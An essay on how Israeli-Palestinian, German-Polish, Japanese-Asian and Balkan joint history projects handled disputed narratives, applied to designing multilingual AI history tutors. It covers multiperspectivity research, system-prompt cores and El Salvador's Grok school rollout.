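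The panel needs to record what it leaves out and why. The tutor can draw on any reliable source to fill in what was left out only to save space, but where an omission hides a disagreement, the panel has to tell the tutor what the disagreement is. If a government has forbidden the panel to mention something that is well established, members should at least refuse to let the system prompt present the subject as unknown. If they cannot do that, they would do better not to put their names to the tutor.

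### Silesia in 1945, in German and in Polish

If a pupil in Dresden asks an AI tutor in German what happened to the Germans in Silesia in 1945, and a pupil in Wrocław asks the same in Polish, they may mean different areas. In German, *Schlesien* usually means the whole historical region, with Breslau, now Wrocław, at its centre. In everyday Polish, *Śląsk* often means only the industrial area around Katowice, part of which had belonged to Poland before the war. In both languages, the tutor should state which area its answer covers.

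The search may also miss the relevant passage. If the German pupil types *Vertreibung*, a system that matches words will find nothing in recommendation 22, because the commission kept the word out. A search by meaning would do better, and the panel can attach the usual terms in both languages to each passage.

Recommendation 22 covers only part of what the pupils need.

| Point | In the 1976 text |
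|---|---|
| Flight and evacuation before the war ended | Yes, with heavy losses |
| Nazi policy in Poland beforehand | Yes, in general terms |
| Removal of most remaining Germans, 1945–47 | Yes, but without naming who carried it out |
| Expulsions before the Allies met at Potsdam | Not dated separately |
| Deaths after the war had ended | No |
| Silesians who were allowed to stay | No |
| Where the new Polish inhabitants came from | No |

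The commission's statement that Poles settled in areas "cleared by the German population" oddly resembles Klett's 1953 edition, in which settlers moved onto land that had become free. Both wordings make it seem that the people who left did so of their own accord.

A panel working today could write a fuller answer and give it to the tutor in both languages. It might read as follows:

> In January 1945 the Soviet army reached Silesia. Many Germans fled or left on the orders of the Nazi authorities in the middle of winter, and thousands died. From June, after Germany's defeat, Polish soldiers drove out many of those who had stayed or come back. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed at Potsdam that the Germans remaining in Poland should go to Germany, and Poland removed most of them by 1947. Some died of hunger, disease or violence, including in Polish camps. Several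 hundred thousand Silesians stayed because the authorities recognised them as Poles. Germany had invaded Poland in 1939, murdered millions of its citizens and expelled Poles from their homes. Many of the Poles who now moved to Silesia had lost their own homes in the east, which the Soviet Union had annexed.

The German answer could add that Germans usually call these events *Vertreibung*, and that many Poles prefer *wysiedlenie*, roughly "removal", because they think the German word leaves out what came before. The Polish answer would explain the same two words, starting with the Polish one, so that neither pupil would be surprised by the other's vocabulary.

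The paragraph also gives the panel a list of facts to test for. If the Polish answers regularly omit the camps, or the German answers regularly omit the invasion of 1939, the panel knows which instruction to add. Testing against recommendation 22 alone would miss the first omission, because the commission never mentioned the camps.

Both delegations could probably sign the paragraph because it describes events without judging them. If one of the pupils then asks whether the expulsion was unjust, the panel has no answer ready that both would sign.

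## Presenting different accounts side by side

When two delegations cannot agree on one account, they can publish both. Israeli and Palestinian teachers did this in a school booklet. Japanese historians did it in official reports, first with South Korean and then with Chinese colleagues, and German and Russian historians did it in the chapters on which they disagreed. But a pupil who reads two accounts may decide that one is true and the other propaganda, or that nobody can know what happened. Teachers have had to work out what pupils should do with the second account, and they call their answer multiperspectivity.

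### What counts as multiperspectivity

The usual definition of multiperspectivity comes from Stradling's *Multiperspectivity in History Teaching*, a guide for teachers that the Council of Europe published in 2003. It defines the term as a way of viewing the past from different perspectives, and a predisposition to do so, that relies on the methods of history as a discipline. A pupil therefore needs both the willingness to consider another perspective and the historian's tools for testing what people with that perspective could have known.

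Stradling has pupils examine an event on three levels, asking what each witness was in a position to see, why people held the views they did, and how later historians have interpreted the evidence. One of his examples is the evening in 1917 when opposition delegates walked out of the Congress of Soviets in Petrograd as the Bolsheviks took power. Four British and American observers were in the hall. John Reed counted fifty people leaving, Albert Rhys Williams about eighty and Louise Bryant a hundred or more, while Morgan Philips Price thought a fifth of the meeting left.

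A textbook that printed those four figures in a row would only be listing perspectives. Stradling insists that using several sources is necessary but not enough, because pupils also have to work out how the viewpoints relate. Here they would ask where each observer sat, how soon each wrote the figure down, and what each hoped for. The young Americans hoped to see a new society, while the British worried about the war with Germany. An AI tutor that writes "some historians say this, others say that" is also only listing perspectives.

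Multiperspectivity also differs from relativism, the view that no account is better than any other. Bridget Martin, a history teacher at an international school in Paris, says pupils have to understand why people in the past acted as they did, but need not agree or sympathise with them. Stradling wants pupils to accept that other people's views may be as valid as their own, and Martin, in *Integrating Multiperspectivity in the History Classroom*, adds that this does not make every view equally valid. Pupils should judge accounts by the evidence, which rules out false balance.

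### Two narratives with a column between them

Sami Adwan, a Palestinian professor of education, and Dan Bar-On, an Israeli psychologist, founded the Peace Research Institute in the Middle East (PRIME). They knew from earlier comparisons that the two sides' schoolbooks differed widely. Israeli books put the number of Palestinian refugees from the 1948 war at 600,000 to 700,000, and Palestinian books put it at more than a million. Bar-On and Adwan (2006), in *The PRIME Shared History Project*, concluded that the two sides were not ready for one joint narrative and perhaps never would be, so they decided to give pupils each side's narrative.

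With two history professors, they chose six Palestinian and six Jewish Israeli teachers. The group held four three-day meetings between March 2002 and January 2003 at a hotel in the Old City of Jerusalem. The second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, was at its height, and until the last minute nobody knew whether the Palestinian teachers would get permits to enter the city. The participants began by telling one another about their names and families, including painful stories about violence by the other side. Then they split into three mixed groups, and each chose an event to write about. One chose the Balfour Declaration of 1917, in which Britain backed a Jewish national home in Palestine, another chose the war of 1948, and the third chose the first intifada, which began in 1987.

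The teachers wrote in both these mixed groups and separate national ones. They worked in English, and at the third workshop they could read both narratives in their own language for the first time. They asked whether a translation was accurate, who a certain person was, and why the other side had treated one event so briefly. Hardly anyone attacked the other narrative as illegitimate. Bar-On and Adwan think the teachers found it easier to accept the other account because they felt safe with their own. The two sides didn't have to negotiate a shared term, as the Germans and Poles had over *Vertreibung*, because the Israeli text could say "War of Independence" and the Palestinian text "Nakba" ("catastrophe").

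The teachers began testing the texts before the booklet was printed. One Palestinian teacher invited pupils home to discuss them because a curfew had closed the school. Some Israeli pupils asked suspiciously whether Palestinian classes were really reading the same thing. Other pupils immediately began arguing against the other side's narrative. An Israeli teacher whose class consisted mostly of migrant workers' children, recent immigrants and Arabs found that they accepted both narratives easily, but she had to teach them the Israeli one first.

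PRIME later extended the booklet to cover most of the twentieth century. According to *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative* (2019), a factsheet by EuroClio, the European association of history teachers, the extended version was meant for pupils aged 15 and over and came out in eight languages. The Israeli narrative ran down the left of the page and the Palestinian one down the right, with a column between them where pupils could write their own thoughts.

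Bar-On and Adwan had avoided approaching the education ministries because they expected an early request to harm the book's chances later. In October 2010 the ministries found out. The Israeli ministry summoned Aharon Rothstein, principal of the only Israeli school using the book, and forbade its use. Fifteen pupils there were reading it in an optional history course. The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics* reports that the Palestinian ministry also banned it that month, after learning that two of its schools were using the Arabic version. The news agency JTA had reported, citing the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, that the Palestinian ministry had approved the book for two schools near Jericho. The ministry may have changed its mind, or *Haaretz* may have been wrong. Almost the whole print run of 2,000 copies ended up in a warehouse near Bethlehem.

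The Israeli ministry said that schools could use only approved books, and this one had never been approved. *Difficult Times for a Visionary Project* (Croitoru 2010) reports that the ministry dismissed talk of a ban as nonsense for the same reason. In an editorial, the *Jerusalem Post* raised a more serious objection, accusing the book of assuming that there is no objective historical truth. This is unfair to the teachers, who never claimed that both narratives were right about everything, but the format does invite the criticism. Pupils who read two refugee figures in two columns need someone to explain how historians count refugees, and the blank space in the book does not give them that explanation.

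### Parallel papers by official historians

The Japanese committees worked for governments, and their members wrote mainly for other scholars. In 2001 South Koreans objected to a nationalistic history textbook that Japan's education ministry had approved, and the two governments agreed on a joint study group, which reported in 2005. A second group, with 17 scholars from each country, worked from June 2007 to March 2010 and produced 2,200 pages. It had subcommittees for ancient, medieval and modern history, and a new one for textbooks, according to History News Network.

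The textbook subcommittee had the hardest task. The Japan Times' *Mutual understanding of history* (2010) reports that the South Korean members said Japanese textbooks had been giving less and less space since 1996 to the women, many of them Korean, whom the Japanese military had used as sex slaves. A Japanese member replied that South Korea's efforts to remove Japanese imperialist thinking after the occupation had eventually turned anti-Japanese. Each side was accusing the other country's schools, and neither had any reason to agree to the other's accusation.

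Japan and China set up a similar project in 2006, with ten historians from each country. The Japan Times' *Japan, China history report to break new ground* (2010) reports that it produced 26 papers, half from each side. Both teams called the war of 1937–1945 an act of aggression by Japan, but they could not agree on how many people Japanese troops killed after taking Nanjing in 1937, according to History News Network's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*. The Chinese historians cited a 1947 war crimes tribunal's figure of more than 300,000 dead. The Japanese historians gave estimates from about 20,000 to 200,000.

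Shinichi Kitaoka, who led the Japanese team, said that writing a single history had never been the plan and would have been impossible in the time available (History News Network, *China-Japan history project ends*). Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the German-Polish commission needed only about four years to agree on its recommendations, though these were far shorter than a report covering two thousand years. The bigger difference was the purpose. Kawashima (2010), in *The Three Phases of Japan-China Joint-History Research*, writes that the two governments mainly wanted to take the politics out of the subject, in the spirit of "agree to disagree". Such a project succeeds once both sides have stated their views calmly, so its members had little reason to argue at length over wording.

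Writing separate papers spared the historians from negotiating over wording, but not from pressure by their governments. Yang (2011), in *Japan-China Historical Understanding for the Citizens Who Do Not Know the War*, writes that the two teams also finished a section on the period after 1945, which was not published at the Chinese side's request. AsiaNews' *Chinese and Japanese study the difficult history of their relations* reports that Japanese analysts thought this was because the section would have had to mention the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. China's government could not control what the Japanese wrote, but it could stop the two sets of papers from being published together. The German-Polish recommendations left out the Hitler-Stalin pact for a similar reason.

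### Joint chapters with exceptions

German and Russian historians used both joint and separate accounts in *Deutschland–Russland*, a three-volume work on their shared history. Its volume on the twentieth century, which Horst Möller and Alexander Chubaryan helped to edit, came out in 2014. A German and a Russian historian normally wrote each chapter together. If they could not agree, each wrote a separate essay, and the volume printed both.

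The German-Russian volume has an advantage over the PRIME booklet, in which every event appears twice, even where the teachers agreed about much of it. Readers of the German-Russian volume can assume that a joint chapter contains what both historians accept, and they can see from two essays on one subject exactly where the dispute lies. The disadvantage is that the writers must first agree on most of the story, and the Israeli and Palestinian teachers of 2002 could hardly have produced joint chapters. In *Tools in Teaching Recent Past Conflicts*, Maier (2017) considers material that former enemies design together key to easing conflicts over the past.

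### What pupils did with two accounts

In *Increasing Understanding or Undermining National Heritage*, Tsafrir Goldberg, an education researcher at the University of Haifa, tested the two-narrative method with 100 Jewish and 78 Arab pupils at Israeli high schools. He randomly assigned each pupil to one of three lessons on the war of 1948 and the origin of the Palestinian refugee problem. Each lesson had about 25 minutes of teaching and 20 minutes of individual reading and writing. In the conventional lesson, a teacher presented the approved textbook's account. In the two-narrative lesson, pupils practised reading without judging, then read excerpts from an Israeli-Palestinian book with both narratives. In the source-criticism lesson, they evaluated conflicting Jewish and Palestinian sources. The texts were equally long, contained roughly the same basic information, and were in each pupil's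 mother tongue.

All the pupils filled in a questionnaire two weeks before the lesson and again right after it. It measured how attached they felt to their nation, how superior to other nations they thought it was, and how much they wanted to learn about the other side's perspective. About two weeks after the lesson, 120 of them met in small groups of Jewish and Arab pupils who had had the same lesson, and tried to agree on who was responsible for the refugee problem and how to solve it. A control group had none of the lessons.

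| Lesson | Arab pupils' interest in the other side, before and after | Jewish pupils' interest, before and after | Mixed groups that agreed on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.87, then 3.36 | 3.18, then 3.15 | 5 of 13 |
| Two narratives | 3.77, then 4.21 | 3.42, then 3.45 | 8 of 15 |
| Source criticism | 4.00, then 4.05 | 3.53, then 3.58 | 12 of 16 |
| None (control) | | | 4 of 17 |

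Only the Arab pupils' interest changed by more than chance could easily explain. It fell when they used the approved textbook, which gave the majority's account without their own. No lesson gave the Jewish pupils only the Palestinian account, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to that.

The figures on agreement come from only 61 conversations. The differences among the four conditions are unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.018), but when Goldberg compared the conditions in pairs, only source criticism and the control group clearly differed. If the conventional lesson and source criticism had worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one observed (5 of 13 against 12 of 16) would still occur about 7% of the time. The gap between the two-narrative and conventional lessons could easily be due to chance. Goldberg also points out that agreement is not a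 goal of history teaching, and that pupils may have agreed partly because they did not want a rare meeting to end badly.

The recorded conversations explain the results better than the averages do. After the conventional lesson, an Arab pupil, Abed, could repeat the textbook's account quite accurately, but he attributed it to "your textbooks" and steered the conversation to the killings. In a source-criticism group, Nira, who was Jewish, mentioned the claim that Arab states had persuaded Palestinians to leave, said she did not know how true it was, and put most of the responsibility on the Israeli military. Her Arab partner, Amani, said she had never heard a Jewish person say that, and then readily accepted that some Palestinians had fled of their own accord. A pair from the two-narrative lesson were just as friendly, but they asked each other how their people had felt and paid little attention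 to evidence.

Goldberg and Ron (2014), in *Look, Each Side Says Something Different*, apparently analysed much the same discussions, with 75 Jewish and 85 Arab pupils. They found that Jewish pupils dominated the conversation less after the two-narrative and source-criticism lessons. On how to solve the refugee problem, groups agreed less often after the conventional lesson than after no lesson. On who was responsible, the groups that had no lesson agreed least. So whether the approved account did any harm depends on the question.

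*Looking at their side of the conflict* (2014), also by Goldberg, reports a result that is awkward for supporters of the PRIME format. Jewish pupils thought their own side less responsible after reading two narratives with empathy, but more responsible after source criticism. Arab pupils' views shifted in the opposite direction in each case. Reading the other side's story with empathy may have reassured the Jewish pupils that everyone had suffered, while source criticism may have made them face particular acts.

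Wansink, Akkerman and colleagues (2018), in *Where Does Teaching Multiperspectivity in History Education Begin and End*, asked five expert Dutch teachers each to design three lessons, on the Dutch Revolt, slavery and the Holocaust, then filmed the lessons and interviewed the teachers. The teachers used several perspectives in almost every lesson but did not treat all of them as equally valid or acceptable, a practice the researchers call "normative balancing". Most of the teachers Wansink's group had interviewed earlier preferred to present the Holocaust from a single perspective, for moral reasons and for fear of relativism. The five teachers in the 2018 study can't represent the profession, but they set limits on the method even though they believed in it.

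All of Goldberg's results come from one lesson in one country. The pupils talked about the 62 years since 1948, so the discussions took place around 2010. Jewish and Arab pupils may react differently to each other's accounts now, after the attacks of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

### What AI models offer when nobody asks

An AI tutor could remove two obstacles that Stradling describes. Covering an event from several sides adds pages, which makes a textbook more expensive, and teachers and pupils can use only sources in languages they read. A tutor has no page limit and can translate a Hebrew order or an Arabic memoir on request. Heafner and Maxwell (2025), in *CIVIC*, hope that AI will show pupils accounts that textbooks often exclude, though they warn that it may repeat the dominant ones.

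The evidence so far supports the warning. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), by Torrey Trust, Robert Maloy and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined 311 lesson plans that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot wrote to cover Massachusetts's civics standards for 13- and 14-year-olds. About 90% of the activities called only for simpler kinds of thinking, such as remembering and explaining. Only about 6% of the plans included what the team counted as multicultural content, such as the experiences of minorities. Including such content is not quite the same as presenting several accounts of a dispute, and the plans date from 2024. Still, the chatbots rarely went beyond the standard account, even though they were writing for teachers, who could be expected to want more than a summary.

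Computer scientists have a name for the behaviour that a panel would want. Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the idea into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025):

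score = number of distinct viewpoints that the answer represents / number of distinct viewpoints on the question

If people hold five distinct views on a question and an answer makes the holders of two of them feel represented, it scores 0.4. A sample of 1,209 Americans, chosen to reflect the US population, judged eight models' answers to 60 questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so the average answer left out more than half of the views.

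A tutor can score low without being at fault, because the measure counts the opinions Americans hold whether or not the evidence supports them. It therefore follows the political test for whether a question is open, rather than Hand's. To get a perfect score, a tutor might have to represent the views of people who deny a massacre. A panel could use the same formula but count only the accounts it has accepted as defensible.

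Training by developers seems to encourage longer, more inclusive answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared models before and after this training. The trained models tended to combine in one long answer information that the untrained ones had spread over several. This is useful in a classroom, because thirty pupils would then read similar answers. But length does not guarantee multiperspectivity, since a long answer can still be a list.

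### A model answer

Suppose that a pupil asks an AI tutor, "Why did the Palestinians leave in 1948?" The panel could give the tutor this answer as an example to follow, in Hebrew, Arabic and English:

> "Leave" covers several different things here. About 700,000 Palestinians, more than half of the Arabs in the country, lost their homes during the war of 1947–49. Most historians now agree that Israeli troops expelled the people of some towns, such as Lydda. Many other Palestinians fled from the fighting or in fear of it, especially after Jewish fighters killed more than a hundred villagers at Deir Yassin. Israel then refused to let most of the refugees return. Historians disagree about whether Jewish leaders planned to remove the Arabs. The Palestinian historian Walid Khalidi argues that they did, and points to a military plan of March 1948 called Plan Dalet. The Israeli historian Benny Morris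 found evidence of many expulsions in Israel's archives, but thinks they resulted from the war and not from an overall plan. Many Israelis mainly blame Arab leaders, who rejected the United Nations' proposal to divide the country and went to war. Many Palestinians reply that no people would have agreed to give up half of its homeland. In April 1948 a British police officer in Haifa reported that Jews there were trying to persuade Arabs to stay. In July an Israeli officer ordered troops to expel the people of Lydda quickly. What can you learn from each document about its own town? What else would you need to find before you could say whether there was a plan for the whole country?

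The first paragraph works like a joint chapter in the German-Russian volume. The panel would set its wording, and the tutor would not present any of it as one side's opinion. The second paragraph attributes each view to a person or a public and gives a reason for it, because a pupil could not check a view introduced only with "some say". Khalidi and Morris disagree about less than their nationalities might suggest, since both describe expulsions.

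The documents come last because Goldberg's two-narrative pupils paid so little attention to evidence. The panel should choose two that point in different directions and don't settle the main dispute, or the exercise would be a trick question. The tutor would have to take them from the panel's own collection and show the originals with their date and author, because a language model working from memory can invent an officer's order that looks real.

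The tutor has to present one of the two historians first, and a pupil who stops reading early may remember only that one. It could choose the order at random so that neither side always comes first. It should not guess the pupil's nationality from a name or language and put that nation's account first, because pupils in Haifa and Ramallah would then get different answers to the same question.

### Could it harden group identities?

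Opponents of the PRIME booklet feared that the other side's account would weaken pupils' attachment to their nation. The opposite worry is that presenting the accounts side by side teaches pupils to pick a side. Shoshana Steinberg, a psychologist who worked on the booklet, told the *Forward* that pupils in the pilot classes became "even more confident that their narrative was right". She meant this to reassure the critics, but it should worry anyone who wanted the booklet to bring the two sides closer.

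Goldberg found no significant change in national attachment or feelings of superiority among Jewish or Arab pupils after any of the three lessons. A single lesson is a weak test of attitudes pupils have absorbed since early childhood, so the result rules out a sudden shift but not a gradual one. The two-narrative lesson did, however, reduce how much responsibility Jewish pupils assigned to their own side.

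The side-by-side format may be part of the problem. Each column represents a whole nation, though Israelis and Palestinians disagree among themselves, and Martin reminds teachers that perspectives vary within a group. In Goldberg's two-narrative discussions, pupils treated each other as experts on what "their" people had felt in 1948, though neither could have known firsthand what people felt sixty years earlier. The model answer reduces this risk by naming individual historians and by stating the agreed facts before any account.

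It does not remove the risk, because a pupil alone with a tutor has no one like Amani to talk to. Much of the trust in Goldberg's groups came from hearing someone from the other side tell a family story or concede a point. A tutor should not invent such a person. A school that can bring pupils together should have them discuss the two documents with each other after working through them with the tutor.

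### Does it tire or confuse younger pupils?

Stradling expects that pupils in the middle years, and weaker pupils in later years, may become confused or even sceptical about history when they learn that historians disagree. Pupils who think learning means memorising what the teacher says find this hardest. He describes a large European survey from the 1990s in which pupils imagined living in the fifteenth century with parents who were forcing them to marry someone they had not chosen. Most said they would have refused in the name of love or natural rights, though obeying was normal at the time.

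Some researchers concluded that teenagers could not yet step outside their own moral views. Others objected that the survey gave the teenagers no information about the fifteenth century, so they could only answer as modern teenagers. If the objection is right, pupils need to know the setting before they meet conflicting accounts. That supports the order of the model answer, though not its length. PRIME wrote for pupils of 15 and over, and Goldberg tested high school pupils, so their results cannot show how a twelve-year-old would cope.

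For a twelve-year-old the same answer could be much shorter:

> In 1948 there was a war over who should rule Palestine, and about 700,000 Palestinians lost their homes. Many ran away because they were afraid. Soldiers forced others to go. People still argue about whether Israel's leaders had planned it. How could a historian find out?

This version leaves out the historians and the documents but keeps the expulsions and the disagreement, so pupils would have to add to it when they are older but would not have to unlearn it. A younger pupil may not know how to answer the final question, in which case the tutor could offer one document and ask who wrote it.

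The tutor should also avoid presenting every topic through side-by-side accounts. Stradling recommends choosing one or two key topics a year for close work with several perspectives, because a full syllabus leaves no time for more. The panel can reserve side-by-side accounts for the disputes on its list. A pupil who asks for the date of the Balfour Declaration should get only the date, 2 November 1917.

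## Adapting the material to each country

The Israeli and Palestinian teachers wrote their booklet for two school systems, while the historians of the Joint History Project, which began in 1999, wrote for about a dozen, from Slovenia to Turkey. They wanted pupils in all these countries to read the same sources on their shared past, but the schools differed in almost everything that affects whether a teacher can use a book. Christina Koulouri, the Greek historian who edited the series, described these differences for the American Historical Association (2019). In Greece the education ministry produces one textbook per subject and year, while other countries let publishers compete. Teachers can spare only a few hours for any topic, and many work from photocopies because their classrooms have no computers.

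Local adaptation means changing the language, examples, order or emphasis of shared material to fit one country's schools. Polish pupils who have to write a 600-word history essay to finish school need different practice from pupils whose exam is multiple choice. Local memory can also affect how textbooks describe an event, even when everybody accepts its date. Greek textbooks call the event of 1453 the fall of Constantinople, while Turkish textbooks call it the conquest of Istanbul.

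### Workbooks for the whole of south-eastern Europe

The Center for Democracy and Reconciliation in Southeast Europe (CDRSEE), which businessmen and diplomats founded in Greece in 1998, ran the project. According to *Out of the Broken Mirror* (Milosheva and Krushe, 2010), an evaluation for the US development agency USAID, historians first compared the region's schoolbooks at seven workshops. At seven more, teachers said they lacked sources from neighbouring countries. The project therefore produced workbooks of documents and pictures, with questions for pupils. Because the workbooks were supplementary material, they didn't need the official approval that textbooks do.

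A committee of 17 historians, textbook authors and teachers oversaw the work. Koulouri and five other editors designed the workbooks, and 14 contributors, one or two from each country, collected the documents. They chose four subjects that every country already taught: the Ottoman Empire, the formation of nations and states, the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and the Second World War. They left out the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, and one participant thought including them would have been "political suicide". In 2003, 41 teachers tested the drafts at four workshops, wrote questions for pupils aged 15 to 18 and demonstrated model lessons. The English edition came out in June 2005, and two more volumes, covering 1944 to 2008, followed in 2016.

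The participants apparently had no national quarrels, but the organisers had picked people who already opposed nationalist teaching. Most of the 39 people Milosheva and Krushe interviewed had worked on the project. When documents contradicted one another, the group sometimes reached consensus by dropping some of them, much as the German-Polish commission had done with awkward subjects.

### Translations, copies and teachers

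Johnson (2012) explains in *Rewriting the Balkans* that the English edition was the master for all translations. Local teams chose the wording, which was hard even for place names, and designed the teacher training. If one team needed a change, the project coordinated it with the other language editions. A local team could therefore adjust how a document read in translation, but could not quietly replace it with a more flattering one. Some authorities also wanted a say, and the education ministry of Tuzla Canton in Bosnia attached conditions about terminology to its approval of the training. EuroClio had similar trouble with *Crossroad of Cultures*, a resource for several countries. Its editors report "heated debate" over terms, which they settled by consulting specialists and the authors.

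By 2010 the four workbooks existed in English and seven regional languages. Montenegrin followed, and the European Fund for the Balkans' website *Joint History Books*, which now offers them free, lists the first four volumes in eleven languages and the last two in four. Print runs were small. According to EuroClio's *Joint History Project I (2005)* (2019), the second English printing in 2009 was 1,000 copies of each workbook. CDRSEE's Serbian edition of the Balkan Wars volume, *Balkanski ratovi*, had 1,500 copies, as did its Croatian edition. The Bosnian edition had 700 copies and the Montenegrin 400. The Turkish edition, *Balkan Savaşları*, had 1,000 copies for a country of more than 70 million people.

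Sources give different figures for how many teachers were trained. Milosheva and Krushe counted more than 700 at 29 workshops by 2009, and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Southeast European Joint History Project* later gave more than 2,000 at 70 workshops. That is 24 to 29 teachers per workshop. Koulouri wrote in 2019 of some 10,000 teachers, which would have taken around 350 workshops of that size. The figure of 2,000 seems safer, since the project's website also gives it. For pupils, the website gives 500,000, while an information sheet in Exit's *Joint History Books* gives 50,000, so one of the two probably has a zero added or missing. A teacher trainer told Johnson that nobody would ever know how many workbooks were in classrooms and how many were on shelves.

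### The missing Albanians

In the First Balkan War, Serbia, Montenegro, Greece and Bulgaria drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its European territory. Serbia took most of Kosovo, where Albanians were the largest group. The Kosovan writer Shkëlzen Gashi reviewed the workbook on these wars chapter by chapter in *The volume “Balkan Wars” fails at documenting crimes against Albanians* (Kosovo 2.0, 2020) and found nothing about the crimes that Serbian and Montenegrin soldiers committed against Albanian civilians. A table of victims gives figures for the countries involved but none for Albanians.

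One excerpt, from a Serbian book of 1913, describes a Serbian soldier with two Turkish boys on his knees, cutting his bread and sharing it with them. The scene may well have happened, but without any account of the killings, a pupil will take it as typical of how the army behaved. The editors could have included the massacres of Albanians reported in the Carnegie Endowment's 1914 inquiry into the wars, since the workbook already quotes other parts of it. Gashi also suggests an excerpt from Dimitrije Tucović, a Serbian socialist who accused Serbia at the time of trying to murder an entire nation. It would have shown pupils that Serbs disagreed among themselves, which was one of the workbook's stated aims.

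Gashi, who praises some other parts of the volume, was looking only for Albanians, and any collection of documents leaves things out. But the Albanians of Kosovo were among the main victims of this war, and nobody representing them had helped to choose the documents. In Periskopi's *Three Kosovo historians try to reason after history books scandal* (2020), three historians from Kosovo say that the project invited them only after 2008, when the first four workbooks were already in print. They sent in many sources, but the editors left out a large part of them and promised to consider the historians' objections in a reprint.

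Kosovo 2.0's *There needs to be a reaction in order to change the (mis)representation* (2020) reports that a second edition of the Balkan Wars volume in 2012 added material about Albanians, but only in the Albanian version. Albanian pupils needed the additions least, because they had probably already heard of the killings, whereas Serbian pupils might have learned about them from the workbook. The project's practice of coordinating changes should have prevented the other versions from omitting this material.

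Word choice can have a similar effect. Kosovo 2.0's *The volume “Wars, divisions, integration” disregards the 1,133 children who were killed* (2020) examines the volume on 1990 to 2008. The volume says "it is believed" that 862,979 Albanians were expelled from Kosovo in 1999, but cites "official UNHCR figures" for the more than 100,000 Serbs who left afterwards. Gashi points out that the first figure also came from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The volume also says NATO bombed Yugoslavia because Serbian forces were "allegedly" carrying out ethnic cleansing. When the volume appeared in 2016, the UN tribunal in The Hague had already convicted senior Yugoslav and Serbian officials of crimes in Kosovo that included deportation.

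### What may change and what may not

A national edition may vary the language, examples, order and emphasis. It may not vary the agreed core, which consists of the facts and terms that every version has to contain. For Kosovo in 1912, the core could be as short as this:

> In October 1912 the Serbian army took most of Kosovo from the Ottoman Empire. Over the following months Serbian and Montenegrin soldiers killed thousands of Albanian civilians and burned many villages. In 1913 the Great Powers recognised an independent Albania but left Kosovo outside it.

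The core text uses "took" because Serbs have usually called the event a liberation and Albanians an occupation. Each edition can explain both words, starting with the one more familiar to its readers.

| Change | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The Serbian edition starts with Serbs who left Kosovo between 1878 and 1912, the Albanian one with Albanians whom Serbia expelled from the Niš region in 1877–78 | Yes, if both editions mention both groups |
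| One edition writes Peć and the other Peja for the same town | Yes, with the other name at first mention |
| The Serbian edition adds the soldier sharing his bread | Yes, beside the killings |
| The Serbian edition spends two pages on the army's victory and one sentence on the killings | Barely, and only if the sentence names the killers and the victims |
| The sentence becomes "The civilian population suffered greatly" | No |
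| The killings appear only in the teacher's guide, or only in the Albanian edition | No |

Every sentence in the last two rows could be true. The fourth row is the hardest to judge, because a Serbian publisher can reasonably say that its pupils need more Serbian history, and a panel has no formula for how little space is too little. A practical test is to ask pupils in both countries the same three questions after reading: who took Kosovo, who killed whom, and what happened to Kosovo in 1913. If pupils can't answer from their own edition, the adaptation has gone too far. Each delegation should also read a translation of the other country's edition before it is printed, as the German-Polish commission hoped to do with new schoolbooks.

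The core that a panel agrees on can be wrong or incomplete, especially if one people had no seat. The panel needs a way to reopen it, and any fact added later should go into every edition at the next printing. Without such a procedure, the rule would only have protected the gap that Gashi found. In countries that share no core, the last step in the table can be normal. RFE/RL's *This Is What A Textbook Is Teaching Young Serbs* describes a widely used Serbian textbook of nearly 400 pages that does not mention the genocide at Srebrenica.

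### Adapting an AI tutor

Publishers adapt a workbook once for each country, and an editor can compare the result with the original. An AI tutor adapts its answer to every pupil. If a twelve-year-old asks it to simplify the passage on Kosovo, the model may well cut it to "Many people died in the war". That sentence fails the test above, and no editor will see it.

A panel can reduce this risk by writing the core itself at two or three reading levels, so that the model doesn't have to decide which facts to leave out for younger pupils. It would add these versions to the document collection in each language and instruct the model in the system prompt to keep their facts in any summary. Each ministry could then add its own layer, with its curriculum order, exam format, local place names and local examples. The panel's audit should include follow-up requests such as "shorter, please" and "explain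 it to my little brother", and count how often a core fact disappears. Testers should also check for added words like "allegedly", since the models in Ortu and colleagues' test softened facts more often than they denied them.

### El Salvador, Estonia and Peru

El Salvador is attempting the largest adaptation of an AI tutor to a single country's schools. On 11 December 2025 its government and xAI (2025) announced that Grok would be introduced in more than 5,000 public schools over two years and reach over a million students, with tutoring "aligned" to the national curriculum. NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025) gives a total of more than 1.2 million public school pupils from kindergarten to high school, so the plan covers most of them.

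The announcement lists no subjects, so history and civics may or may not be included. Basenor's *Grok in El Salvador's Classrooms* (2026), a vendor's blog post and a weak source, names mathematics, science and language arts. Pupils could still ask about history if it were left off the list. In December 1981, during the civil war, Salvadoran soldiers killed nearly a thousand people in and around the village of El Mozote. A tutor aligned to the curriculum could cover the massacre in whichever year schools teach the war, and use examples from the pupil's region. If it said that the villagers had died in fighting between the army and the guerrillas, it would be rewriting the event. The word "aligned" doesn't distinguish adapting the lesson from rewriting the event, and if the curriculum left out the massacre, a perfectly aligned tutor might too.

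xAI's announcement does not name an auditor either. It promises that the company and the government will develop the system together, with attention to local contexts and safety, but that leaves the two parties to check their own work. An outside check would be particularly useful here. Newsday recalled in its report on the deal that xAI had removed posts by Grok earlier in 2025 that appeared to praise Hitler. The government has shown little interest in regulation. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes the director of its Bitcoin office, who contrasted the country with a world that "builds regulatory walls around AI".

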